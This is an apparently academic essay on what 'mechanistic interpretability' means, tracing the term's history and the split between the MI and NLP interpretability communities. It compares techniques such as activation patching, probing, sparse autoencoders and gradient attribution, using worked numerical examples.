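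Some MI research is already contrastive. Wang and colleagues measured GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary" over "John", so their circuit helps explain why the model predicted one name rather than the other. But they picked that contrast, and a user who expected the sentence to end with "his brother" would want to know why it didn't, which the circuit might not explain.

Miller also argues that experts on a model are badly placed to judge whether an explanation helps lay people. However, he mainly discusses everyday explanations of particular events rather than scientific explanations of general relationships. His findings therefore apply more directly to explaining why a loan was refused than to giving a general account of induction heads.

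In *Human-centered Explainable AI*, Ehsan and Riedl (2020) ask "explainable to whom?" An engineer and a passenger may need different explanations of the same self-driving car. In their usage, an explanation need not show exactly how the model works. Their case study is rationale generation, in which a neural network produces plain-language reasons for an AI agent's actions. The agent played the video game *Frogger*. Ehsan and Riedl trained the network on over 2,000 explanations from sixty people who played the game and explained their moves aloud.

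One version of this network received only the part of the screen that the agent used, a small area around the frog. Another received the whole screen, and Ehsan and Riedl expected it to give fuller reasons that might cite information the agent had not used. Participants preferred detailed rationales when the context allowed. People may therefore prefer an explanation that matches the agent's decision less closely. Ehsan and Riedl accept some loss of accuracy to give lay users explanations they can follow in real time.

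In their later paper *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) question the value of looking inside the model at all. They describe a teenage relative who wanted to use ChatGPT to summarise texts for homework. When they tested it on one of their own papers, it made up the authors' names and added a third dimension to a framework that had two. They ask how knowing what activates "neuron #2142" would help the boy, and conclude that explainability depends on the audience as well as the model.

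The example shows that an explanation of one neuron is useless to this reader, but by their own principle it may still be useful to someone trying to repair the model. Research on internals can also produce advice that lay people can use. Few users of CLIP would want to study its neurons, but all would benefit from knowing that a written label can make the model misidentify the object it is stuck to.

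Vaughan and Wallach, in *A Human-Centered Agenda for Intelligible Machine Learning*, define a system as intelligible if the people concerned can understand and monitor its behaviour well enough to achieve their goals. Intelligibility therefore depends on the audience. A rejected loan applicant may want to know what to change, while a data scientist looking for a bug may find that answer unhelpful. Vaughan and Wallach also distinguish a structural mental model, which helps a person understand how a system works, from a functional one, which only helps the person use it.

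They have evidence that intuition is a poor guide to what helps. With collaborators, they asked people to estimate apartment prices using a simple model. Participants who saw the model's weights and only two features were best at guessing what it would predict. But seeing the weights made participants worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, probably because they had too much information.

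There is a good argument for mentioning an audience in the definition of explanation. Otherwise, a full record of a network's calculations would be hard to reject as an explanation. MI also has an audience, which Williams and colleagues say is primarily researchers and developers. But the audience can't determine whether an explanation is true, as the *Frogger* participants' preferences illustrate.

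Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, sensibly separate generating an explanation from presenting it, and propose that researchers check the first mainly with algorithmic tests and the second with user studies. On this view, being "human-centred" is a requirement that can apply to any explanation, including a mechanistic one, rather than a third kind of explanation alongside behavioural and mechanistic ones.

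### Three separate questions

The threefold division mixes up three questions: what access to the model a method requires, what the method explains and in what terms, and who has to understand the result. Gradient saliency shows how the first two can come apart. Take a network with two inputs, one hidden activation and one output:

*h* = max(0, 2*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = 3*h*

For the input (2, 1), *h* is 3 and *y* is 9. The saliency of each input is the rate at which *y* changes as that input changes:

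∂*y*/∂*x*₁ = 3 × 2 = 6

∂*y*/∂*x*₂ = 3 × (−1) = −3

This calculation uses all three of the network's weights (2, −1 and 3), but *h* does not appear in the result. A network with the weights 6, −3 and 1 would have a hidden activation three times as large but the same outputs and saliency scores. So a researcher can't tell from the scores which network produced them.

A researcher without the weights could estimate the scores from behaviour alone. Raising *x*₁ from 2 to 2.01 raises *y* from 9 to 9.06, which is 6 times the change in *x*₁. Doing this for each of an image's 150,000 pixel values would take about 150,000 extra runs, so having the weights saves a lot of work. But either way, the explanation describes how the output depends on the input.

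Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) requires access to a model's internals, but it explains predictions in terms of a concept that the user chooses. The user supplies example images of a concept such as "striped", and a linear classifier finds the direction in the model's activations that distinguishes them from other images. TCAV then measures how sensitive a prediction is to changes along that direction.

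The table applies the three questions to five methods:

| Method | What access does it need? | What does it explain, and in what terms? | Who has to understand it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Inputs and outputs | One output, by features of the input | Users or developers |
| Gradient saliency | Weights and activations | One output, by features of the input | The method leaves this open |
| TCAV | Activations and gradients | Predictions, by a concept with a name | People who know the concept |
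| The curve circuit in InceptionV1 | Weights and activations | Detection of curves, by components and their connections | Researchers |
| Rationale generation for *Frogger* | The agent's observations and actions | One action, by reasons a player might give | Lay users |

Calling saliency methods "behavioural" or "post-hoc" obscures how much access to a model they need. Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding*, contrast post-hoc methods with mechanistic ones and class both LIME and Grad-CAM as post-hoc. Yet LIME needs only a model's inputs and outputs, while Grad-CAM uses the activations of an internal layer to produce a heatmap over the image. "Post-hoc" is also a poor label because, as Davies and Khakzar note, any explanation of an opaque network comes after the fact, including explanations based on circuits.

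Dividing work into mechanistic and human-centred leaves no clear place for methods like TCAV, which use a model's internals to produce an answer that lay people may understand. As a result, authors disagree about where TCAV belongs. Vaughan and Wallach list it next to LIME as a way of explaining predictions, while Davies and Khakzar treat the concept vectors it relies on as linear probes, which puts them on the mechanistic side.

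Researchers can make claims about internal processes using behaviour alone. Cognitive psychologists often did this because they could not observe mental representations directly. For example, they inferred the limits of working memory from how many items people could recall. The cognitive revolution changed what psychologists tried to explain more than what they could observe. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, had full access to many networks from the start, and some used it to make saliency maps. The analogy with behaviourism therefore holds for what researchers try to explain, but not for what they can observe.

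"Human-centred" also covers explanations of something outside the model. Ehsan and Riedl describe a salesman who follows an AI system's price recommendation and loses the client. The system had shown him which features it considered, but not that most of his colleagues had rejected its recommendation, or that a director had sold the product at a loss because of budget cuts during the pandemic. Ehsan and Riedl propose attaching such records to the system's recommendations, a practice they call social transparency. This would change both what the explanation is about and who can use it, without requiring access to the model's internals.

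## The historical record: where the term came from and how two communities formed

Wang and colleagues called their GPT-2 study mechanistic and Vig and colleagues did not, though none of the proposed rules or taxonomies separates the two studies. The history of the label explains much of this. Chris Olah introduced it in computer vision, where it marked a real difference in method. He and others then brought it to language model research, where another group was already studying the models' internals.

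### A name to set circuits apart from saliency maps

In the late 2010s, "machine learning" largely meant image classification. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Saphra's analysis of ICML 2020 papers, which found that more than three times as many referred to CVPR, the main computer vision conference, as to any ACL conference. Interpretability in vision mostly meant saliency maps, which were losing credibility. Between 2016 and 2020, critics published a string of papers challenging them and related methods, including *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*.

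Olah saw the effect on his colleagues at Google Brain. In posts from 2024, which Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint, he recalls a walk with a senior colleague shortly before he left the company. The colleague had been put off the whole subject by saliency maps and told him that all interpretability was "bullshit". Olah wanted to show such sceptics that his work was different, so that they would "give it a second look". When he started the interpretability team at OpenAI, he used "mechanistic" to describe its goal of understanding how a network's weights map to algorithms. He had already told a similar story in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (Olah, 2023), where he offered to discuss the doubts of anyone in his audience who agreed with the colleague.

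The term described a method, but it also had a social use from the start. Olah needed a new term because the old one had a bad reputation.

These recollections date from several years later, and writing from the time only partly supports them. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, a 2018 article in the online journal *Distill*, lists saliency maps among "impoverished interfaces" for studying a network, but it also counts attribution among the field's powerful methods. It criticizes how researchers present their results, which is milder than the distrust Olah remembers.

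The approach made its public debut in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, the first essay in the Circuits thread, a series in *Distill*. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) observed that most interpretability research looked for simple explanations of a whole network's behaviour. They proposed studying individual neurons and weights instead, even if this took thousands of hours. They claimed that networks contain understandable features, which are often single neurons; that weights connect these features into circuits; and that similar features and circuits form in different models. They called these claims speculative and said that the first and third were not entirely new.

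"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Three of these concerned the curve circuit, and one was that the circuit had been successfully rebuilt by hand. A saliency map could not support those three arguments, because it scores pixels and leaves out the connections between neurons.

Olah explains the goal of mechanistic interpretability by comparing a trained network to compiled software. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into a binary file that a machine can run. A network's parameters are like that binary, but they come from training, and there was never any source code. Researchers try to recover what the source code would have been. Neurons or combinations of neurons are like variables, and the weights are like instructions. The images that researchers generate to show what excites a neuron are like variable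 names. They suggest what the neuron does, but a careful researcher has to check the weights. Elhage and colleagues used the same comparison in 2021 in what Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the first explicit definition of the field.

So in computer vision in 2020, a reader could have distinguished the new work from most other interpretability work without knowing who wrote it, by checking whether a paper traced connections between neurons or highlighted pixels.

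### An existing field in language research

NLP researchers were publishing studies of linguistic structure inside neural networks by 2016. Many initially struggled to find an audience, but the first BlackboxNLP workshop, in November 2018, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any ACL conference. In July 2020, four months after *Zoom In* appeared, ACL gave interpretability its own track at the main conference.

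These researchers sometimes borrowed saliency methods from computer vision. More often they studied a model's internals through probes, attention patterns, the geometry of representations, and individual neurons. Some even used similar vocabulary. For example, Yonatan Belinkov's 2018 doctoral thesis used "mechanisms" for the way a network implements an algorithm internally.

Several members of the Circuits project moved to Anthropic, where in December 2021 they began the Transformer Circuits thread, a new series about transformers, the type of network behind current language models. Their report on induction heads followed in March 2022. Saphra and Wiegreffe treat it as an advance because earlier studies had described predictable attention heads one at a time, while this one explained how pairs of heads work together. They say it excited NLPI researchers too. But they argue that MI's goals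 and methods in language were "a direct continuation of the existing field", and they call the resulting confusion over terms a historical accident.

The continuation was more direct for some techniques than for others. BlackboxNLP was already three years old when the first Transformer Circuits paper appeared, so the contrast that had given "mechanistic" its meaning in vision was largely missing when the term entered NLP.

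### Separate channels

Many people who took up MI came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they believed that language models might pose an existential risk to humanity and that understanding the models better could reduce it. Since 2021 many have entered the field through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), a programme that prepares people for AI safety research.

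Until mid-2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers shared most of their findings on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, and at invitation-only workshops. They rarely published at academic conferences or even posted preprints. Some members of the alignment community opposed publication because they thought the findings could help developers build more dangerous systems. Others disagreed. A pseudonymous critic wrote in 2023 that Anthropic would gain more from academics with years of experience in related mathematics than from "lesswrong posters".

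Some of these channels were open. Olah and colleagues ended the introduction to *Zoom In* by inviting anyone interested to join the project's Slack group. But Saphra and Wiegreffe say that many NLPI researchers did not know the MI community was growing. MI researchers may have taken NLPI researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest. Popular guides to MI often begin their review of language-model research in 2021 or 2022, so newcomers who rely on them miss the first years of BlackboxNLP.

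Part of Saphra and Wiegreffe's argument is circular. They sort papers by lead author, so their finding that MI papers come from a particular network of people is true by definition. They partly avoid this problem by noting that most of the papers they count as MI either use the label or appeared in MI venues. The forums, the training programme and the dates don't depend on how they sort papers, and these are enough to show that two groups worked on language models with little contact.

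### The dispute in the participants' own words

By 2022, Neel Nanda, a leading MI researcher, had written a guide for newcomers that, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, avoided a strict technical definition of the field. He said that MI "feels distinct" from other interpretability research and attributed the difference to its "culture", its "research taste" and its ways of judging evidence.

Nanda's examples show how hard it was to separate mechanistic from non-mechanistic work by technique. He counted activation patching as MI and credited it to a 2022 paper by Meng and colleagues, known as ROME, but he classed ROME as non-mechanistic. This is defensible if purpose matters, because Meng and colleagues used the technique to edit facts stored in a model, but then the technique can't be what makes a paper mechanistic.

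Saphra and Wiegreffe add that the MI community has stopped distinguishing itself from saliency, since its members now use gradient-based attribution. They overstate their case. Attribution patching, which Nanda described in 2023, uses gradients to estimate how much a model's internal components affect its output. The mathematics is close to that of a saliency map, but it scores parts of the network rather than pixels or words, so some of Olah's original contrast still holds.

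The two communities met when MI researchers began to publish at academic conferences. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the first paper at such a conference to describe itself as MI appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2023. NLPI researchers complained on social media that they had seen much of the work before. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many claims in one post "were published in the past", and that such omissions were not unusual. Tim Davidson found it exciting but worrying to watch the MI community "rediscover" known geometric structures. Belinkov welcomed a paper on reading and controlling a model's representations, but said that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years.

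Saphra and Wiegreffe reprint these posts in full, with permission, and some of them fit the story less well than the excerpts suggest:

- Belinkov was writing about a paper by Andy Zou, Dan Hendrycks and others. This was evidently the paper on representation engineering, which its developers present as an alternative to MI.
- Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Yoav Artzi as saying that work from the MI community was "not new". In the full post he says that an *ability* of language models is probably not new.
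- Michael Saxon did complain that many people who study language models ignore ACL research. But he partly blamed policies that put early-career researchers at a disadvantage in sharing preprints and publicising their work, and said that these drove people out.

The posts show frustration, but two members of the NLPI community selected them, and nobody has measured how many of their colleagues shared it. Andreas's comment about authors' social networks is also weak evidence, because he admitted that he didn't fully understand the difference and ended the comment with a question mark.

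Belinkov also tried to bring the groups together. He told MI researchers that the NLP community was interested in their work and asked them to submit it to ACL conferences and BlackboxNLP, even if they disagreed with other approaches. In 2023 BlackboxNLP invited MI researchers to a panel on their field, where participants discussed the division and Nanda conceded that MI researchers had made more effort with general machine-learning conferences than with specialised NLPI venues. A year later, in their talk at the same workshop, Saphra and Wiegreffe said that MI researchers still "rarely attend", despite the invitations.

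### Reasons on the MI side

MI researchers had practical reasons to stay away from academic venues. ACL's policy on preprints discouraged them, as Saphra and Wiegreffe acknowledge, although ACL has since changed it. Academic papers also took more work than forum posts. Nanda wrote in 2023 that he was revising his study of how a network learns modular arithmetic to suit "academic interests and language". He said this was a lot of effort, but hoped it would make more academics aware of MI.

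MI researchers also felt they had to win acceptance from machine learning as a whole. Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) describes "political battles" with other parts of machine learning to establish MI as a legitimate subfield. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024* (2024), which announced what it describes as the first academic MI workshop, calls the event a "lagging indicator" of growing legitimacy. People who see themselves as outsiders have a reason to keep a distinct name, especially when some of their audience considers the rest of the field worthless, as Olah's colleague showed.

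AI safety researchers did not all support MI either. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite several posts from 2023 that question whether MI does much to prevent catastrophe, including Charbel-Raphaël Segerie's *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. The two researchers think the alignment community may one day turn away from MI and withdraw some of its funding, though they expect many researchers to continue. The MI and AI safety communities therefore overlap but are not the same.

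### Why NLPI researchers adopted the label

Saphra and Wiegreffe list the incentives to work on mechanistic interpretability (MI). Charities associated with effective altruism (a movement that tries to direct money and effort to where they will do the most good) had given millions in grants for MI. Student societies at elite universities discussed existential risk and MI over free meals. Sasha Rush, a professor at Cornell Tech, asked people who had not yet started a PhD which research area excited them most, and the overwhelming answer was MI. He said he didn't know how that had happened. Supervisors can attract students more easily if their work is known as MI.

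According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, many NLPI researchers responded by using the term to show that they were part of the conversation. Nanda was pleased by this change. He wrote in 2024 that many people who didn't seem to identify with effective altruism were now using the term for their own work.

As members of the community, Saphra and Wiegreffe are well placed to see these pressures, but they give no case of a researcher who adopted the label to get a grant or a student. A simpler explanation, though only a partial one, is that the label suited NLPI researchers' work, which already met the broad technical definition. It would have suited their work just as well in 2020, but they adopted it only after it had become popular.

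Some differences remained after the two communities came to share a label. In 2024 NLPI researchers were more likely to use linguistics and automata theory. MI researchers paid more attention to circuits and to how abilities develop during training. They also often followed Anthropic's lead, and many papers on sparse autoencoders followed its promising results in 2023. These habits would help a reader somewhat in sorting anonymous papers, since one that applied a theory of grammar would probably come from NLPI. But the reader would be guessing at the authors' background from the topic, and the topics overlapped. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that NLPI researchers had also studied training and sparse representations, and that interest in linguistics was growing in MI.

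### Sharkey's history of successive waves

Lee Sharkey, an MI researcher at the company Goodfire, tells a history that doesn't separate MI from NLPI. He argues that MI took almost all its concepts, methods and standards from computational neuroscience and connectionism, the study of intelligence through networks of simple connected units. For example, MI researchers collect the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly, much as Hubel and Wiesel did in 1959. They also disable parts of a network, as neuroscientists disable a small region of a brain by heating or cooling it.

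Sharkey uses the philosopher Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. People often call MI pre-paradigmatic, meaning that it has no paradigm yet. Olah and colleagues used that word for interpretability in *Zoom In*, where they complained that researchers had no shared sense of how to evaluate their work. Sharkey replies that MI has had a paradigm all along and has passed through "waves" within it.

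The first wave lasted from about 2012 to 2021. Many people doubted that neural networks contained any interpretable structure, so finding some was enough. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things were a problem. One neuron in InceptionV1 reacts to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues explain that such neurons make circuits harder to understand, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them could have 25.

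The second wave began in 2022 with research on superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Researchers then used sparse autoencoders and similar methods to separate the features. By 2025 Sharkey thought this wave was in crisis. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature, larger autoencoders split features that smaller ones had kept whole, and attempts to use the features for practical tasks had mixed results. He suggests a third wave might come from parameter decomposition, which splits up a network's weights instead of its activations. His team works on this method, and he says it is unproven because it is not yet scalable or robust enough.

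Sharkey explains why MI researchers changed their methods by describing the problems they ran into, while Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why the same methods carried different names. Both explanations could be right. They also agree, from opposite sides of the divide, that MI did not invent most of its methods, though each history traces them to a field its writer knows well.

Sharkey's account also gives little support for a firm boundary around MI. His first wave includes a 2013 paper by Simonyan and colleagues, which Saphra and Wiegreffe cite as an example of gradient-based saliency, the kind of work Olah coined the term to exclude. It also includes a 2013 study of recurrent networks by Sussillo and Barak, which Sharkey calls "extremely mechanistic in flavour" but says people may have overlooked. When a reader questioned this example, he agreed that people don't usually count it as MI and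 said "ultimately the boundary is fairly arbitrary". This concession is significant because it comes from inside the MI community and is unrelated to NLPI's complaints about credit.

Sharkey calls his overall argument vague and subjective, and accepts that MI could reasonably count as pre-paradigmatic if one sees it as a branch of machine learning. In the comments, a reader with a background in neuroscience pointed out that almost every science tests what happens when you turn something up or down, so interventions are weak evidence of a special link with neuroscience. Another complained that Sharkey had left out XAI and interpretable machine learning, except for work by people "affiliated with the rationalist scene" (the community around LessWrong), and asked why MI researchers ignored most research that did not carry their label.

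That second complaint is largely fair. Sharkey discusses neuroscience at length but gives no account of XAI or NLPI as fields, although both had studied some of the same problems. The omission suggests that in 2025 a well-informed member of the MI community could still write its history without thinking of NLPI as part of it, though it doesn't make his sequence of waves wrong.

### Wider and wider usage, 2024 to 2026

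The organisers of the main MI workshops have described the field differently each time. Barez, Chan and colleagues wrote *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* for ICML 2024. The description in Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025) was for NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno wrote *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* for ICML 2026.

| Workshop | The organisers' description of mechanistic interpretability |
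|---|---|
| ICML 2024 | "reverse-engineering trained neural networks to understand their learned algorithms and internal structure" |
| NeurIPS 2025 | Work that advances our ability to "use the internal states of neural networks to understand them" |
| ICML 2026 (proposal) | "the study of how neural networks function" |

Of these descriptions, only the 2024 one mentions a network's algorithms. The 2026 proposal doesn't mention internals either, and taken literally it would include behavioural tests, since they too reveal something about how a network functions. But the workshop's home page, ICML's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2026), describes methods to "analyze and understand a model's internals", so the organisers had not dropped the condition that methods study internals.

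Usage in AI safety has changed in a similar way. By 2026 "mech interp" could mean any technique that uses a model's weights or activations to understand, explain or predict its behaviour, and the older project of reverse engineering a network was called "ambitious mech interp". Some people still object to calling a linear probe "mech interp" when it identifies no mechanism. The 2026 workshop reflects the broader usage. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno designed their programme to encourage debate between "pragmatic and ambitious approaches", which treats both as mechanistic interpretability. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards the pragmatic side.

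Workshop descriptions are imperfect evidence, because organisers want to attract submissions. The 2025 organisers said they took an "expansive view", and the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) invited replications, critiques, datasets and teaching materials. The workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) welcomed "all aspects" of the field without defining it. The 2024 announcement had already welcomed work on model internals that was not "traditional" mech interp. The organisers' description of the field has therefore changed more than the range of work they would accept. Still, over 600 people attended the 2025 workshop, so many researchers now meet the term in its wider sense.

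The label therefore does little to exclude NLPI. Olah originally wanted to distinguish working out a network's algorithm from explaining its outputs in some other way, and the word "ambitious" now marks that distinction more than "mechanistic" does.

People and topics have also begun to move between the communities. Saphra was on the panel at the ICML (2024) workshop, and BlackboxNLP's *Accepted Papers* for 2025 include a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, the technique most closely associated with the MI community. Although the term began in computer vision, *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision*, a proposal on the grants site Manifund, argues that the focus on language models has left a gap in our understanding of vision models.

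## The same techniques under different labels

If "mechanistic" named a method, researchers using the same technique would usually give their work the same label. Activation patching, probing and sparse coding are good test cases because all three are now standard tools of MI and were used earlier in NLPI.

### Activation patching

Vig and colleagues took their method from the statistics of medical trials. Suppose a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their illness. Causal mediation analysis separates the drug's direct effect from its indirect effect through the aspirin, called the mediator. Vig and colleagues treated each neuron or attention head in GPT-2 as a mediator and measured its indirect effect with a technique researchers now call activation patching. Mediation analysis suits models better than patients, because nobody can observe the same patient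 both with and without the drug, but a researcher can run the same sentence through a model repeatedly.

In the same year, *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) used almost the same operation to study how BERT, a language model from Google, handles negation. "The children are not holding plants" implies "The children are not holding flowers", but without "not" the implication runs the other way. An algorithm can solve every example in the paper's dataset by finding which of the two words that differ is more general, then reversing the answer if the sentences contain "not".

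To test whether BERT works this way, they saved an activation from BERT's run on one example and inserted it into the run on another. If the activation held the relation between the swapped words, BERT's answer should flip whenever the two examples had different relations, and otherwise stay the same. They called this an interchange intervention and ran it about 7 million times at one location, once for every pairing of their 2,678 examples. BERT behaved as the algorithm predicts within four groups of examples, the largest with 98. That is a small part of the dataset, but if the insertions had affected the output at random, the expected number of groups larger than 20 would have been below 10⁻⁸.

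Two years later, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores its facts. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts like "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". Using a method they called causal tracing, they added random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, then repeated the noisy run with one activation restored to its original value. Across 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 of those points.

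All these experiments, and the circuit study by Wang and colleagues, use one operation:

effect = M(run A with an activation taken from run B) − M(run A)

| Study | Run A | Run B | The researchers' name for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | A sentence about a nurse | The same sentence about a man | Causal mediation analysis |
| Geiger and colleagues | One pair of sentences | Another pair | Interchange intervention |
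| Meng and colleagues | A prompt with noise added | The same prompt without noise | Causal tracing |
| Wang and colleagues | A sentence with a repeated name | A sentence with three unrelated names | Path patching |

The choice of runs affects what a researcher can conclude. Restoring an activation in a damaged run shows that the activation is enough to partly recover the answer, while damaging it in a normal run shows that the model depended on it. Researchers can make either choice whether or not they call their work mechanistic.

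Path patching's restriction to chosen routes also had a precedent in the work of Meng and colleagues. They froze the outputs of the MLP blocks at their noisy values, then restored an earlier activation, so its effect could travel only by routes that avoided those blocks. They described this as a way to study "path-specific effects", a term from the statistical theory that Vig and colleagues also used.

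Work that uses the same technique does not always get the same label. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda defines mechanistic interpretability (MI) as reverse engineering a network's learned weights into algorithms that people can understand. Saphra and Wiegreffe report that his guide counted activation patching as MI but did not count ROME, the paper by Meng and colleagues that he credited with the technique.

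Meng and colleagues presented their model editing as a test of an explanation. From their tracing results, they proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the last token of the subject's name. They then changed the weights of one such block so that it would return a new fact, and wrote that success would "demonstrate fine-grained understanding of the association-storage mechanisms". The test was weak, because on one benchmark the edited model gave the target answer 99.8% of the time and ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer achieved 99.6%. Still, they were testing a claim about a mechanism, which distinguishes their work from editing that makes no such claim.

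Researchers have since used ROME, which a leading MI researcher had placed outside the field, to study circuits. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) repeats the causal-tracing experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, and uses ROME and its successor to change one fact at a time. The aim is to find where knowledge appears in attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how a model's features contribute to an output.

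### Probing

NLPI researchers popularised probes between about 2015 and 2019. According to Barez and colleagues, these researchers tested whether a layer's activations contained information about grammatical categories, the roles of words in a sentence, or sentence length. Many early studies found that lower layers represent local features of a text.

The results soon looked less impressive because, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recall, many probes appeared to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. If a probe can succeed on a model that has learned nothing, its accuracy partly measures what the probe itself can learn.

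John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019. The researcher trains a second probe of the same kind on a control task with random labels. Nothing in the model could have prepared it for those labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorising them. The researcher then calculates the difference:

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

For example, a probe with 95% accuracy on real labels and 90% on random ones would have a selectivity of 5 points. A simpler probe might score 88% and 55%. It would be less accurate, but its selectivity of 33 points would make it much better evidence about the model.

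Geiger and colleagues used this check before their interventions. A probe could read the relation between the swapped words accurately and selectively at 34 of the 36 locations they examined in BERT. This ruled out most worries about memorisation but hardly narrowed down where BERT uses the information. They said explicitly that probes could not settle that question, so they turned to interventions.

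Researchers also disagreed about how complex a probe should be. A linear probe can find only properties that lie along a direction in the activations, and a network may represent some properties in other ways. A more powerful probe can find these too, but it may do much of the computation itself. Davies and Khakzar give the extreme example of systems that describe pictures by feeding the output of a fixed image network into a language model trained to write captions. Formally, the language model is a probe of the image network, but its fluent captions would be poor evidence that the image network represents English.

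Probes then returned under the MI label. Some MI researchers train linear probes on labelled examples, for instance to distinguish true statements from false ones. Others use the logit lens, which a pseudonymous blogger introduced in 2020. It applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would predict next if it stopped there. Saphra and Wiegreffe compare the logit lens to the NLPI probes that imitated the model's processing. They add that it has drawn the same criticism as older probes, that its causal explanation is largely incomplete.

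Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he called simple and boring but effective. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, count probes as MI, although they distinguish searching for concepts chosen in advance from reverse engineering. *Unboxing the Black Box* notes that probing long predates MI and that people now often classify it as mechanistic. The same linear classifier, trained on the same activations, could therefore have been called NLPI in 2018 and MI in 2024. The classifier still established only a correlation, so the label changed because the field using the technique had changed.

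### Sparse coding

Sparse coding is older than both communities. In 1996 the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field used it to study how a visual system might represent natural images. It describes each image with a few elements from a large set, leaving the rest inactive. Barez and colleagues write that sparse autoencoders build directly on decades of such work.

NLP researchers applied the idea to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words. The individual numbers usually mean little to a person. A sparse embedding is a longer list, mostly zeros, in which researchers hope each nonzero number stands for something recognisable. Subramanian and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to produce such embeddings in 2018, and Saphra and Wiegreffe cite their study, among several, as evidence that NLPI researchers had long been interested in sparse representations.

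Teams that included MI researchers published the first widely noticed SAE results on language models in 2023, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. These SAEs extract features from a model's activations, which depend on the rest of the sentence, whereas a traditional word embedding gives "bank" the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about money. The model also uses these activations in later computation, so a researcher can switch off a feature and measure how the output changes. This makes SAEs useful for causal experiments that can't be done with a table of word embeddings alone.

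That difference alone does not separate MI from NLPI. In 2021, Yun and colleagues had already used dictionary learning, the general name for finding such a set of elements, on activations inside BERT, a transformer. The 2023 studies made the approach popular and showed that it worked on newer models.

### Gradients at the input and inside the network

Olah coined "mechanistic" to distinguish his work from saliency maps, so the use of gradients in MI looks like the clearest case of one technique under two labels. The formulas support this. Let *L* be some measure of a network's output, such as the score of one answer. To compare an input *x* with a baseline *x*′, a researcher can score the change in the input as

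(*x* − *x*′) · ∇*L*

where ∇*L* lists how fast *L* changes as each part of the input changes. Taking the terms of this sum one at a time gives a score for each part of the input. In attribution patching, the researcher does the same for an inner layer, with activations *a* and *a*′ from the two runs:

(*a* − *a*′) · ∇*L*

Now ∇*L* lists how fast *L* changes as each activation changes. A small network shows what a researcher learns from each version. It has two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

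*h*₁ = ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂)

*y* = 2*h*₁ − *h*₂

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. With the baseline *x*′ = (1, 0), both hidden units equal 1, so *y* = 2 − 1 = 1. With *x* = (2, 1), *h*₁ is 3 and *h*₂ is still 1, so *y* = 6 − 1 = 5, which is 4 more than at the baseline.

Both hidden units are active throughout, so the network simplifies to *y* = 2(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − (*x*₁ − *x*₂) = *x*₁ + 3*x*₂. The output rises by 1 when *x*₁ increases by 1, and by 3 when *x*₂ increases by 1. Its rates of change with respect to *h*₁ and *h*₂ are 2 and −1.

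| Quantity | Value in the baseline run | Value in the other run | Change | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| *h*₁ | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| *h*₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Both pairs of scores add up to 4, the whole rise in the output. The input scores show that *x*₂ accounts for three quarters of the rise, while the hidden-unit scores show that all of it passes through *h*₁. A researcher could not have learned from the input scores that the two input changes cancel in *h*₂.

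She can confirm the hidden-unit scores by patching. If she runs the baseline again with *h*₁ set to 3, the output is 5. If she instead takes *h*₂ from the other run, the output doesn't change. Gradients are faster because ordinary patching needs a new run for every component, while one backward calculation gives the gradients for all of them.

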